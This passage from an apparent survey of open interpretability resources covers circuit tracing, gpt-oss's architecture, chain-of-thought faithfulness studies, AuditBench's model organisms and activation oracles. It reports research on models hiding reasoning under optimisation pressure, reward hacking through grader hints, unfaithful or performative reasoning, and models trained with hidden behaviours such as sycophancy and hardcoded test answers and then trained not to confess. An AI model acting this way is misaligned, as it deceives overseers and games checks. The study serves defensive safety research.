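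Storing the activations also takes a lot of space. Lindsey and colleagues report that 1 billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes. One reason to store so much is to shuffle the tokens before training. Anthropic's team had found that results were significantly worse without shuffling, but the joint post reports that skipping it made training less stable and had little effect on the final result. EleutherAI's training code computes activations as needed instead of storing them, which suits groups with only a few chips.

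CLTs may still be worth the money. Anthropic's team found that, at equal training cost, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. The joint post also favours CLTs, even at similar parameter counts, but describes the per-layer results as not dramatically worse. Training a CLT probably shouldn't be the first expense for an outside group that already has per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope.

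### The library and what it supports

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer as Anthropic fellows, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. Anthropic released the library as the first public version of its method. At release, it supported only two models, and the transcoders for one of them, Gemma 2, came from Gemma Scope, another lab's research release.

The library uses existing transcoders rather than training its own. It builds the graph, displays it and lets the user change latents. Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk until the program needs them, so tracing takes about as much memory as running the model alone. They recommend a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Tracing the 2-billion-parameter model also works on Google Colab's free machines.

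Support has since grown. The package page for *circuit-tracer* version 0.5.0, which another developer published from a copy of the main code, lists transcoders for Gemma 3 and the smaller gpt-oss model.

| Version | Models added | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Qwen3 (4 billion); CLTs for the Gemma and Llama models | Lin |
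| November 2025 | Other Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion | Hanna and colleagues |
| Version 0.5.0 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion; a CLT for gpt-oss-20b | *circuit-tracer* |

Gemma 3 needs a different software backend, which the package page describes as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. But researchers with the necessary hardware can trace a model more than ten times the size of the largest one supported at launch.

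Anyone without the hardware can use Neuronpedia, which draws a graph within seconds. Researchers can also upload graphs they made with other software or for other models. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, counted almost 5,000 graphs two weeks after the release, and the total had passed 7,000 by August. The site added steering for Gemma 2 that month, so visitors can now run the Dallas tests in a browser.

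It also provides automatic labels, which Hanna and colleagues' library lacks when run locally. Older labelling methods relied on the words on which a latent was most active, and often missed latents that predict the next word. One of these was labelled "citation numbers". Neuronpedia's team then showed the labelling model the tokens that came next, which were all 8s, and the label became "say 8". Lin acknowledges that the new method could miss subtler patterns that develop over a longer text.

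### What the replications found

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode Research and Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the joint post in August 2025. Several of these groups had written their own versions of the method. They reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, and their graphs mostly made sense, though some latents were unreadable and some pieces were missing. The behaviours they could study were often less interesting than those in Anthropic's work because the models were smaller.

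One study found latents in the Llama model that track where a clause ends. In a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause, and altering these latents changed how the model continued the sentence. Hanna and colleagues reproduced another of Anthropic's results in Gemma 2. The model completed a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan using separate latents for basketball and for Spanish. When they suppressed the Spanish latents, the model continued in English.

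Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that its best cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 79 latents active per token and matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time. Some latents responded only to years ending close to 11 and promoted larger numbers. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

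An earlier study of the same behaviour had found less specialised parts. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow latents probably result from how transcoders learn. Training a sparse network favours breaking a general rule into special cases, each active only occasionally.

Arithmetic raises the same problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph shows one set of latents estimating the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. "Lookup" latents connect them, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the 6, the model's answer changed to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. If suppressing the 9 had worked the same way, the model would have added 6 to 6 and produced 92, but its answer was 91.

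Other researchers have presented evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The original paper treated the two accounts as complementary. The joint post is more critical of the graphs, and warns that transcoders can "shatter" a shape into many latents because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometry. A list of lookup latents could then predict every answer correctly and still describe poorly how the model adds.

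### How this compares with the work on Claude

Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens and had 30 million latents, 12 times as many as the larger open CLT for Gemma 2. The company hasn't published Haiku's size, so it's hard to say how much the two models differ in size.

The more capable model was reconstructed less accurately, even with a larger cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Haiku's CLT had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 latents active per token. The 18-layer research model's CLT was a third of the size, yet its error was 11.5%, with only 88 latents active per token. Tracing today's frontier models equally well could therefore require much larger CLTs than anyone outside a lab can train.

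The share of prompts that the graphs explain is less certain. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's work, reports satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. This figure depends on what researchers find satisfying, so it isn't comparable with the 50% and 59% figures for matching the next token. Lindsey and colleagues give no percentage for open models, but they report that error terms often keep them from tracing the important steps.

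Neuronpedia also displays Anthropic's published graphs for Haiku. Outsiders can examine and regroup them, but they can't make a graph for a new prompt or change a latent and see what Haiku does. With Gemma 2 they can do both, so they can test an explanation.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the text around option B, but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many prompts where this gap made the graph useless.

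Attention is difficult to include because how much one token attends to another depends on a pair of latents, one at each token, so the number of possible explanations grows with the square of the number of latents. Anthropic published an extension that covers attention later in 2025, but nobody had reproduced it on open models by the time of the joint post. Neuronpedia has since added graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that also trace attention. Tracing attention is the most important fix so far, although it gives researchers more to interpret.

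Error terms are a bigger problem for safety research because they tend to be largest on unusual text, which many jailbreaks use. In one example, Haiku refused a request written in scrambled capitals for password-stealing software. On the scrambled words, nearly every node in the graph was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Larger CLTs reduce the errors, with diminishing returns. Lindsey and colleagues also tried training transcoders to preserve the whole model's predictions. This narrowed the gap between the predictions made with transcoders and the original model's from 0.33 to 0.20 on their measure, but the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, and they abandoned the idea.

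A graph also includes only active latents, but sometimes what matters is that a latent stayed inactive. In Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress the latents for being unable to answer. To understand why Haiku invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why those "can't answer" latents were off. Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin. This worked, but they had to know which prompts to compare.

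Each graph covers one prompt, so a researcher can see how a model added 36 and 59 without learning how it adds in general. Feature splitting, which affects transcoders as well as SAEs, makes it difficult to combine graphs. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them.

An alternative is to study the weights between latents directly, since these don't depend on the prompt. But many of the strongest weights connect latents that are never active together, so those weights have no effect. When the researchers kept only latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense. They had much less success outside narrow subjects like this. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues still listed combining several graphs as an unsolved problem.

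Long prompts are difficult too, because each extra token adds active latents. In August 2025, Neuronpedia limited prompts to 64 tokens. The site had just added Qwen3, a reasoning model, so that people could compare the model's internal steps with its written chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens.

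## What does gpt-oss let researchers study?

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Google didn't build Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 to do this, so researchers who want to know whether a model's written reasoning is honest need something other than Gemma Scope. With gpt-oss, they can read the reasoning in full and look at the activations behind it.

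The two models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI says it hopes they will speed up safety research. It also released the tokenizer, prompt-formatting code and some example tools for the models to use, but no interpretability tools.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary transformer has one MLP in each layer. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 smaller ones, called experts, and the smaller model has 32. For each token, a component called the router gives every expert a score, and only the four with the highest scores run. The output is a weighted sum:

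output = p₁·E₁(x) + p₂·E₂(x) + p₃·E₃(x) + p₄·E₄(x)

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄))

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of chosen expert i, and sᵢ is that expert's score. If the four scores were 2, 1, 1 and 0, the experts' weights would be 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

This design means the model does much less computation per token than its size suggests. About 114.7 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters are in the experts, and the four out of every 128 experts that it uses for a token contain 3.6 billion. Attention adds 0.96 billion, and the last step, which turns the final activation into predictions, adds 0.58 billion. These add up to the 5.1 billion "active" parameters that OpenAI reports. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters per token. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the router could pick any of them for the next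 token.

### Why the larger model fits on one GPU

OpenAI stores the experts' weights in a format called MXFP4. Each weight takes 4 bits, and every 32 weights share an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. If everything else takes 16 bits, the larger model's size is:

| Part | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 114.71 billion | 4.25 | 60.9 GB |
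| Everything else | 2.12 billion | 16 | 4.2 GB |
| Total | 116.83 billion | | 65.2 GB |

That is 60.7 gibibytes, almost exactly the 60.8 that OpenAI gives for the file. An 80 GB GPU would have about 15 GB left over.

The model needs some of that space to store data about earlier tokens. Half of its 36 layers can use the whole text so far, and each of these stores 1,024 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, these 18 layers need about 37 kilobytes per token, or 4.8 GB for the longest text the model accepts (131,072 tokens). The other 18 layers use only the most recent 128 tokens and need very little space.

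If all its weights were 16-bit, the model would take up 234 GB, which three such GPUs would barely hold. The same calculation gives 13.8 GB for the smaller model, which OpenAI says can run with 16 GB of memory.

### Reasoning effort and training

Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a line in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Higher settings produce longer chains of thought. OpenAI's results for the larger model show how much this helps:

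| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, no tools) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Researchers can use the reasoning-effort setting to compare short and long reasoning from the same weights. Extra reasoning adds 42 points in competition mathematics but only 4 on MMLU, where the model can apparently answer most questions without it.

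OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason using much the same process as it used for o4-mini. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempted problems, and training reinforced the attempts that earned a reward. Larger OpenAI models may have written some of the examples, which would make gpt-oss partly a product of distillation, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether they did.

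### Leaving the chain of thought alone

OpenAI says it put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning text of either model. Its earlier research found that models under this kind of pressure could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. Suppose a model writes that it will fake some test results, and then fakes them. If a developer penalises the sentence, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence.

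If a developer has trained a model's reasoning to look good, innocent reasoning is poor evidence that the model is behaving well. Researchers who study gpt-oss can probably rule out this problem.

OpenAI's announcement gives an example of the model's reasoning differing from its answer. The instructions forbid the model to say the number 5 in any form, and the user asks what "chive" becomes if "ch" changes to "f". The model writes "five" several times in its reasoning while working out how to avoid it, then answers without using the word. OpenAI says the model often disobeys instructions in its reasoning but follows them reliably in its answers. One would expect this if training had mostly shaped the answers, though OpenAI chose the example.

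The word "direct" leaves open the possibility that training shaped the reasoning indirectly. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning included reasoning, the model learned part of its reasoning style by imitation. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Rewards based only on the answer can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI presumably means that it never scored the reasoning itself, but outsiders can't check this because the company hasn't published the reward signals.

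The reasoning gpt-oss produces can include false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarising it first.

### Does the reasoning admit what influenced the answer?

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the larger gpt-oss model and 11 other open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then six more times, each with a different hint pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others placed it in the question's metadata, in an automatic grader's key, or in an answer key that someone had accessed without permission. The sixth moved the wrong answer to position A.

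If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

gpt-oss-120b scored 84.9%, the second-highest rate. The others ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size. Someone reading gpt-oss's reasoning would therefore have missed the hint in about one influenced answer in seven.

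The score depends on the judging method. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave gpt-oss 94.7%. The hints were also unusually explicit, which Young thinks is one likely reason DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study but only 39% in an earlier Anthropic one. gpt-oss would probably also score lower with subtler hints.

For the hint about an earlier conversation, gpt-oss scored 16.7%, but this hint rarely worked. It influenced 650 answers across all 12 models, or about 54 per model, compared with 3,232 for the stolen answer key. Any change to a prompt can change a model's answer by accident, and an accidental switch to the hinted answer would count as unfaithful. When a hint rarely works, these accidental switches could make up a large share of the cases.

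The grader hint also gives some evidence about reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. This hint told the model that the grader only checked for a particular letter. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 77.7% of the answers it influenced, compared with 53.9% for the professor's opinion.

This result offers only limited reassurance, because the models had read about the flaw but had not been rewarded for exploiting it. Young cites the earlier Anthropic study, in which models that learned to use hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Researchers could repeat that training on gpt-oss and test the model at intervals to see when it stops mentioning the hints.

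A separate keyword search found the hint mentioned in gpt-oss's reasoning in 93.0% of cases and in none of its final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the information. Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, so the final text may have been too short to mention anything else. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would not have known that hints were involved.

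Young's study needed the model's full reasoning, which gpt-oss provides. Users of OpenAI's closed models at the time, such as o3, saw only summaries. The study didn't need the weights, because Young ran gpt-oss through a commercial API.

### When does the model settle on an answer?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire and Harvard used models' weights as well as the text they generated to look for "performative" reasoning, in which a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it hadn't. They studied gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond.

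The researchers cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to the cut, made the model answer immediately (a method called forced answering), and had a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer the model had committed to, if any.

Ordinary linear probes did little better than guessing, probably because no single token reliably contains the answer. The researchers instead trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, for every layer, using activations from every token. Storing gpt-oss's activations from all layers takes about 207 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. Young found that the model's median chain of thought was 951 tokens long, so one response would take about 200 megabytes, and responses to all 5,280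 MMLU questions would take about a terabyte. This is a lot of data for a student but far less than Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers summarised the difference by comparing how fast the predictions improved:

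performativity = |rise in probe accuracy − rise in monitor accuracy|

They calculated this for each 5% of the chain of thought and took the average. A score near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the activations do. They repeated the calculation with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
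| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss both scored much higher on MMLU, which fits OpenAI's finding that extra reasoning hardly helps there. On the harder questions, gpt-oss's text lagged behind its activations, while DeepSeek-R1's kept up. The exact size of that difference is uncertain because gpt-oss writes fewer steps, which makes its curves noisier.

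"Performative" may be too strong. A probe could detect which option looks right before the model has settled on an answer. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself gives the answer, but a person who guesses correctly at once may still have good reason to check. The monitor could also decline to name an answer, while the other two methods had to choose one. Still, the reasoning text often doesn't show how confident the model is, which is a problem for anyone relying on that text to monitor the model.

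Some parts of the reasoning seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. These responses contained less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the rest. For gpt-oss, such moments tended to come before a change in the probe's prediction, so writing the words may have helped to change the answer. But these timing patterns shifted when Boppana and colleagues changed the size of the window they searched.

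The results are mildly encouraging for monitoring models' written reasoning on difficult tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps have to contain useful information. But in tests of DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it, probes could generally predict the larger models' answers earlier in the reasoning than the smaller models' answers, so a task that needs written reasoning today may not need it in a later model.

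Young's high score for gpt-oss doesn't conflict with this, because a model can acknowledge that a professor's opinion influenced it and still write three paragraphs of deliberation after settling on the answer.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI didn't publish the base model, the training data, any checkpoints or the reward signals, so outsiders can observe unfaithful reasoning but can't easily find out where it came from.

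The missing base model is a particular problem for studying faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, to see whether it got worse. The paper also finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Outsiders could run the comparison themselves if OpenAI published a version of gpt-oss from before post-training.

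The MMLU results are also harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the training data included the test questions. If gpt-oss saw many of them during training, it might have memorised the answers, and its reasoning would look performative for that reason alone.

A fully open model may be a better choice for these questions. In Young's study, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 had a faithfulness rate of 81.0%, close to that of gpt-oss. It was less capable, answering 73.3% of the questions correctly without hints, compared with 85.0% for gpt-oss, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for access to the training data.

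### Problems for interpretability tools

Residual-stream tools work on gpt-oss much as they do on other models, but replacing an MLP is harder. A transcoder for gpt-oss has to imitate the router and all 128 experts in a layer, and the router can choose about 10.7 million different sets of four experts.

The router also runs only the highest-scoring four experts for each token. If the fourth and fifth have almost equal scores, a tiny edit to an activation can swap one for the other and change the output abruptly. Gradient-based methods can miss this change because they assume that small edits have small, smooth effects. Anyone who steers gpt-oss or ablates a latent should therefore check whether the edit changed which experts ran. Transcoders are evidently still possible, since circuit-tracer supports one for gpt-oss-20b.

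The mixture-of-experts design could also make some of the work easier. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses SAEs to argue that the experts in such models have narrow specialities that people can recognise. If that holds for gpt-oss, the router's choices would give researchers clues about what the model is doing with each token, without extra work.

The 4-bit weights of gpt-oss hinder research less than one might expect. OpenAI used them during post-training, so the published model is the one it trained, not a less precise copy made afterward. Researchers can also record and edit activations at higher precision.

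Changing the weights is harder. Before scaling, an MXFP4 weight can take only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, and a weight that moved from 2 to 2.01 would round back to 2. Researchers can convert the weights to 16 bits, but then the larger model no longer fits on one GPU. They can also keep the weights fixed and train a small adapter, or use gpt-oss-20b, which takes about 42 GB at 16 bits.

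The prompt format, called harmony, poses a more mundane problem. It puts reasoning, tool calls and the final answer in separate channels, and OpenAI says using it correctly is critical to getting the best from the models. In a multi-turn conversation, for example, the software should remove the reasoning from earlier turns. A researcher who got this wrong might report a formatting mistake as a flaw in the model.

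### Known weaknesses and the red-teaming contest

Researchers could start with weaknesses that OpenAI found in its tests. In one test, a user tries to make the model say a phrase that the system prompt forbids. gpt-oss-120b avoided the phrase 78.0% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain why the open models do worse. When it couldn't search the web, gpt-oss-120b also gave false answers to 78% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

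OpenAI launched a public red-teaming contest alongside the models, with $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety issues. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and focused on gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI said that experts from its staff and other labs would judge the entries, and that it would publish a report and a set of tests based on the confirmed findings. Because OpenAI can't recall the weights, such a contest mainly benefits later models and the researchers who want realistic flaws to study.

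### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of each model fine-tuned to classify content. The user supplies a post and a written policy, such as a forum's rules, and the model reasons about whether the post breaks the policy. An ordinary classifier learns one policy from labelled examples and needs retraining when the policy changes, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard only needs the new policy. It also writes out its reasoning, which a human moderator can check.

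Interpretability researchers benefit from having the same model before and after a known kind of training, because they can give both versions the same post and compare the activations to see what the training changed. This partly makes up for the missing checkpoints, but it doesn't show how gpt-oss itself learned to reason.

### Is there a successor?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight language model since gpt-oss. In spring 2026, a user on OpenAI's developer forum was still asking for a 48-billion-parameter one distilled from GPT-5.5 (*Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*). OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no open-weight model. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* covers two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and doesn't mention open weights for either. Outside researchers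 who want both the full reasoning and the activations of a general-purpose OpenAI model are still working with gpt-oss, which dates from August 2025.

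## What other tools and test models have labs released?

Labs have released model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Researchers can check their findings against that known flaw, which they can't do when they search Gemma or gpt-oss for a hidden one. Labs have also released tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences, software that automates behavioural tests, and small models designed to be easy to interpret.

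### AuditBench

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, a team of Anthropic staff, fellows and outside researchers, released 56 model organisms covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

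All 56 models start from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The team trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. Transcript distillation used 3,000 conversations in which a version of Claude acted out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen PRISM-4 behave this way. The model adopted the behaviour even though these documents only described it.

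At first, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to the launch post by Sheshadri and colleagues. A model that confesses when asked is a poor stand-in for one that is good at hiding, so the team trained the models not to confess. An automated system extracted confessions, another model rewrote them to remove anything revealing, and the team trained on the rewritten versions. A stronger variant, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and it cut the rates to about 2% and 1%.

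The team combined two ways of implanting a behaviour with two ways of concealing it, which gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models. It also released a set based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, along with the training data and the code for making more models.

### What a known answer makes possible

AuditBench grew out of a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three of the teams found it. A person can do this exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can repeat it with no memory of earlier attempts.

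Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of 56 models and 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648, which is too many for human volunteers to do.

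Because researchers already know the answer, they can also count misses, which they can't do with an ordinary model. But a developer can't use AuditBench to measure how often the investigator agent would report a problem in a model that has none, because every model in the set had something to find and the agent could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty.

### Which tools helped the investigator

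The most successful tools make the model write something other than a normal answer. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion, it continues raw text with no chat format. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second AI model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

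| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, exposed the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. This worked in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped reveal this behaviour.

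These internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, the investigator did slightly worse using them than it did by only chatting. Conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training were the hardest. Nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate on those models, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

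SAEs did help occasionally. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and an investigator that could only chat with it found this out in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, which showed unusual activity in latents related to AI governance, the investigator succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often turned up good evidence without helping the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator never used unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. On the model that hardcodes answers, an SAE latent pointed to competitive programming formats, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigations because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator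 followed up on those false admissions.

This is bad news for interpretability tools, but it's hard to say how bad. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of an SAE. On the other hand, the test models may have internals that are unusually easy to interpret. The team cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves a small, interpretable trace in a model's activations, and a flaw that arose by accident over a long training run might leave a fainter one.

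"Black-box" tools have been successful, but outsiders may still need a model's weights to use some of them. User sampling and raw text completion require control over the exact format of the prompt, which anyone who has downloaded a model has but many commercial chat APIs don't give.

### Reading an activation with the logit lens

The cheapest way to turn an activation into words is the logit lens, which needs no training. A model normally converts only its final activation into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies that last step to an activation from an earlier layer:

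p = softmax(W_U · x)

Here x is the activation (after the model's usual rescaling), W_U is the grid of weights that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ranking the tokens by probability shows what the model might have produced if it had stopped at that layer. This method works on any open-weight model, but a list of single tokens is a limited way to describe a motive or a plan. In AuditBench, the logit lens helped the investigator little on any type of model.

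### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher can give it the activations from a conversation and ask in English what the model is hiding. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a separate oracle for each of several models. The team, which includes several Anthropic researchers, published its code, trained oracles and a demonstration.

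The oracle begins as a copy of the model it will study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation, followed by the question. At an early layer, the software adds each activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation under study, h is the oracle's own activation, and ‖ ‖ means length. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). The software scales v down to length 5 and adds it to h, which gives (3, 9). If v were (0, 2), the result would be the same, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length.

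Training uses about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model received. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In most, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations, and researchers can make as many of these examples as they like from any collection of text. Training took 90 hours of H200 time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 10 hours of H100 time for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, both within a university group's budget.

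To check the oracle's answers, Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models whose secrets they already knew. In one test, a Gemma 2 model helps the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a Llama model follows coded instructions that it won't reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but did worse on the third.

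In a separate test, oracles had to state invented biographical facts that the researchers had trained into a model, such as a fictional person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The higher score might mean that oracles work better on closed models, although the team trained the Claude oracle somewhat differently.

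### Problems with activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle often guesses wrongly and isn't trained to express uncertainty.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers in the MATS training programme, supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, tried the published oracles on ordinary reasoning models. About half of the answers (49.4%) were too vague to be useful, for example that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific but wrong. When a model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

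Correct answers are also hard to interpret. The oracle was trained to recover nearby words, so it may repeat what the text says without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. The MATS team tested this by giving a model complete problems and versions that lacked information needed to solve them. They then compared the oracle's answers on identical stretches of neutral text from both versions, where the model's activations differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

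An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. The team used an oracle that was itself a fine-tuned Qwen model to try to uncover facts about Tiananmen Square and other censored subjects in a Qwen model. The oracle revealed the facts at least as readily without activations. Anyone can easily check for this by removing the activations, asking the same question, and seeing whether the answer changes.

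Oracles did well at detecting subtle steering. When the team steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle mentioned the mysteries of the sea before the model's own writing noticeably changed. Fine-tuning a model to have one hidden behaviour may affect its activations much as steering does. If so, the good results on models with secrets could come partly from a signal that ordinary models don't have.

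The MATS tests were small, and some comparisons were biased toward the alternatives. For instance, a linear probe did better than the oracle at detecting answers that deferred to the user, but the team tested the probe on the same data used to train it. The team remains optimistic about the general approach and suggests training oracles on reasoning text and teaching them to express uncertainty.

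### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of latents.

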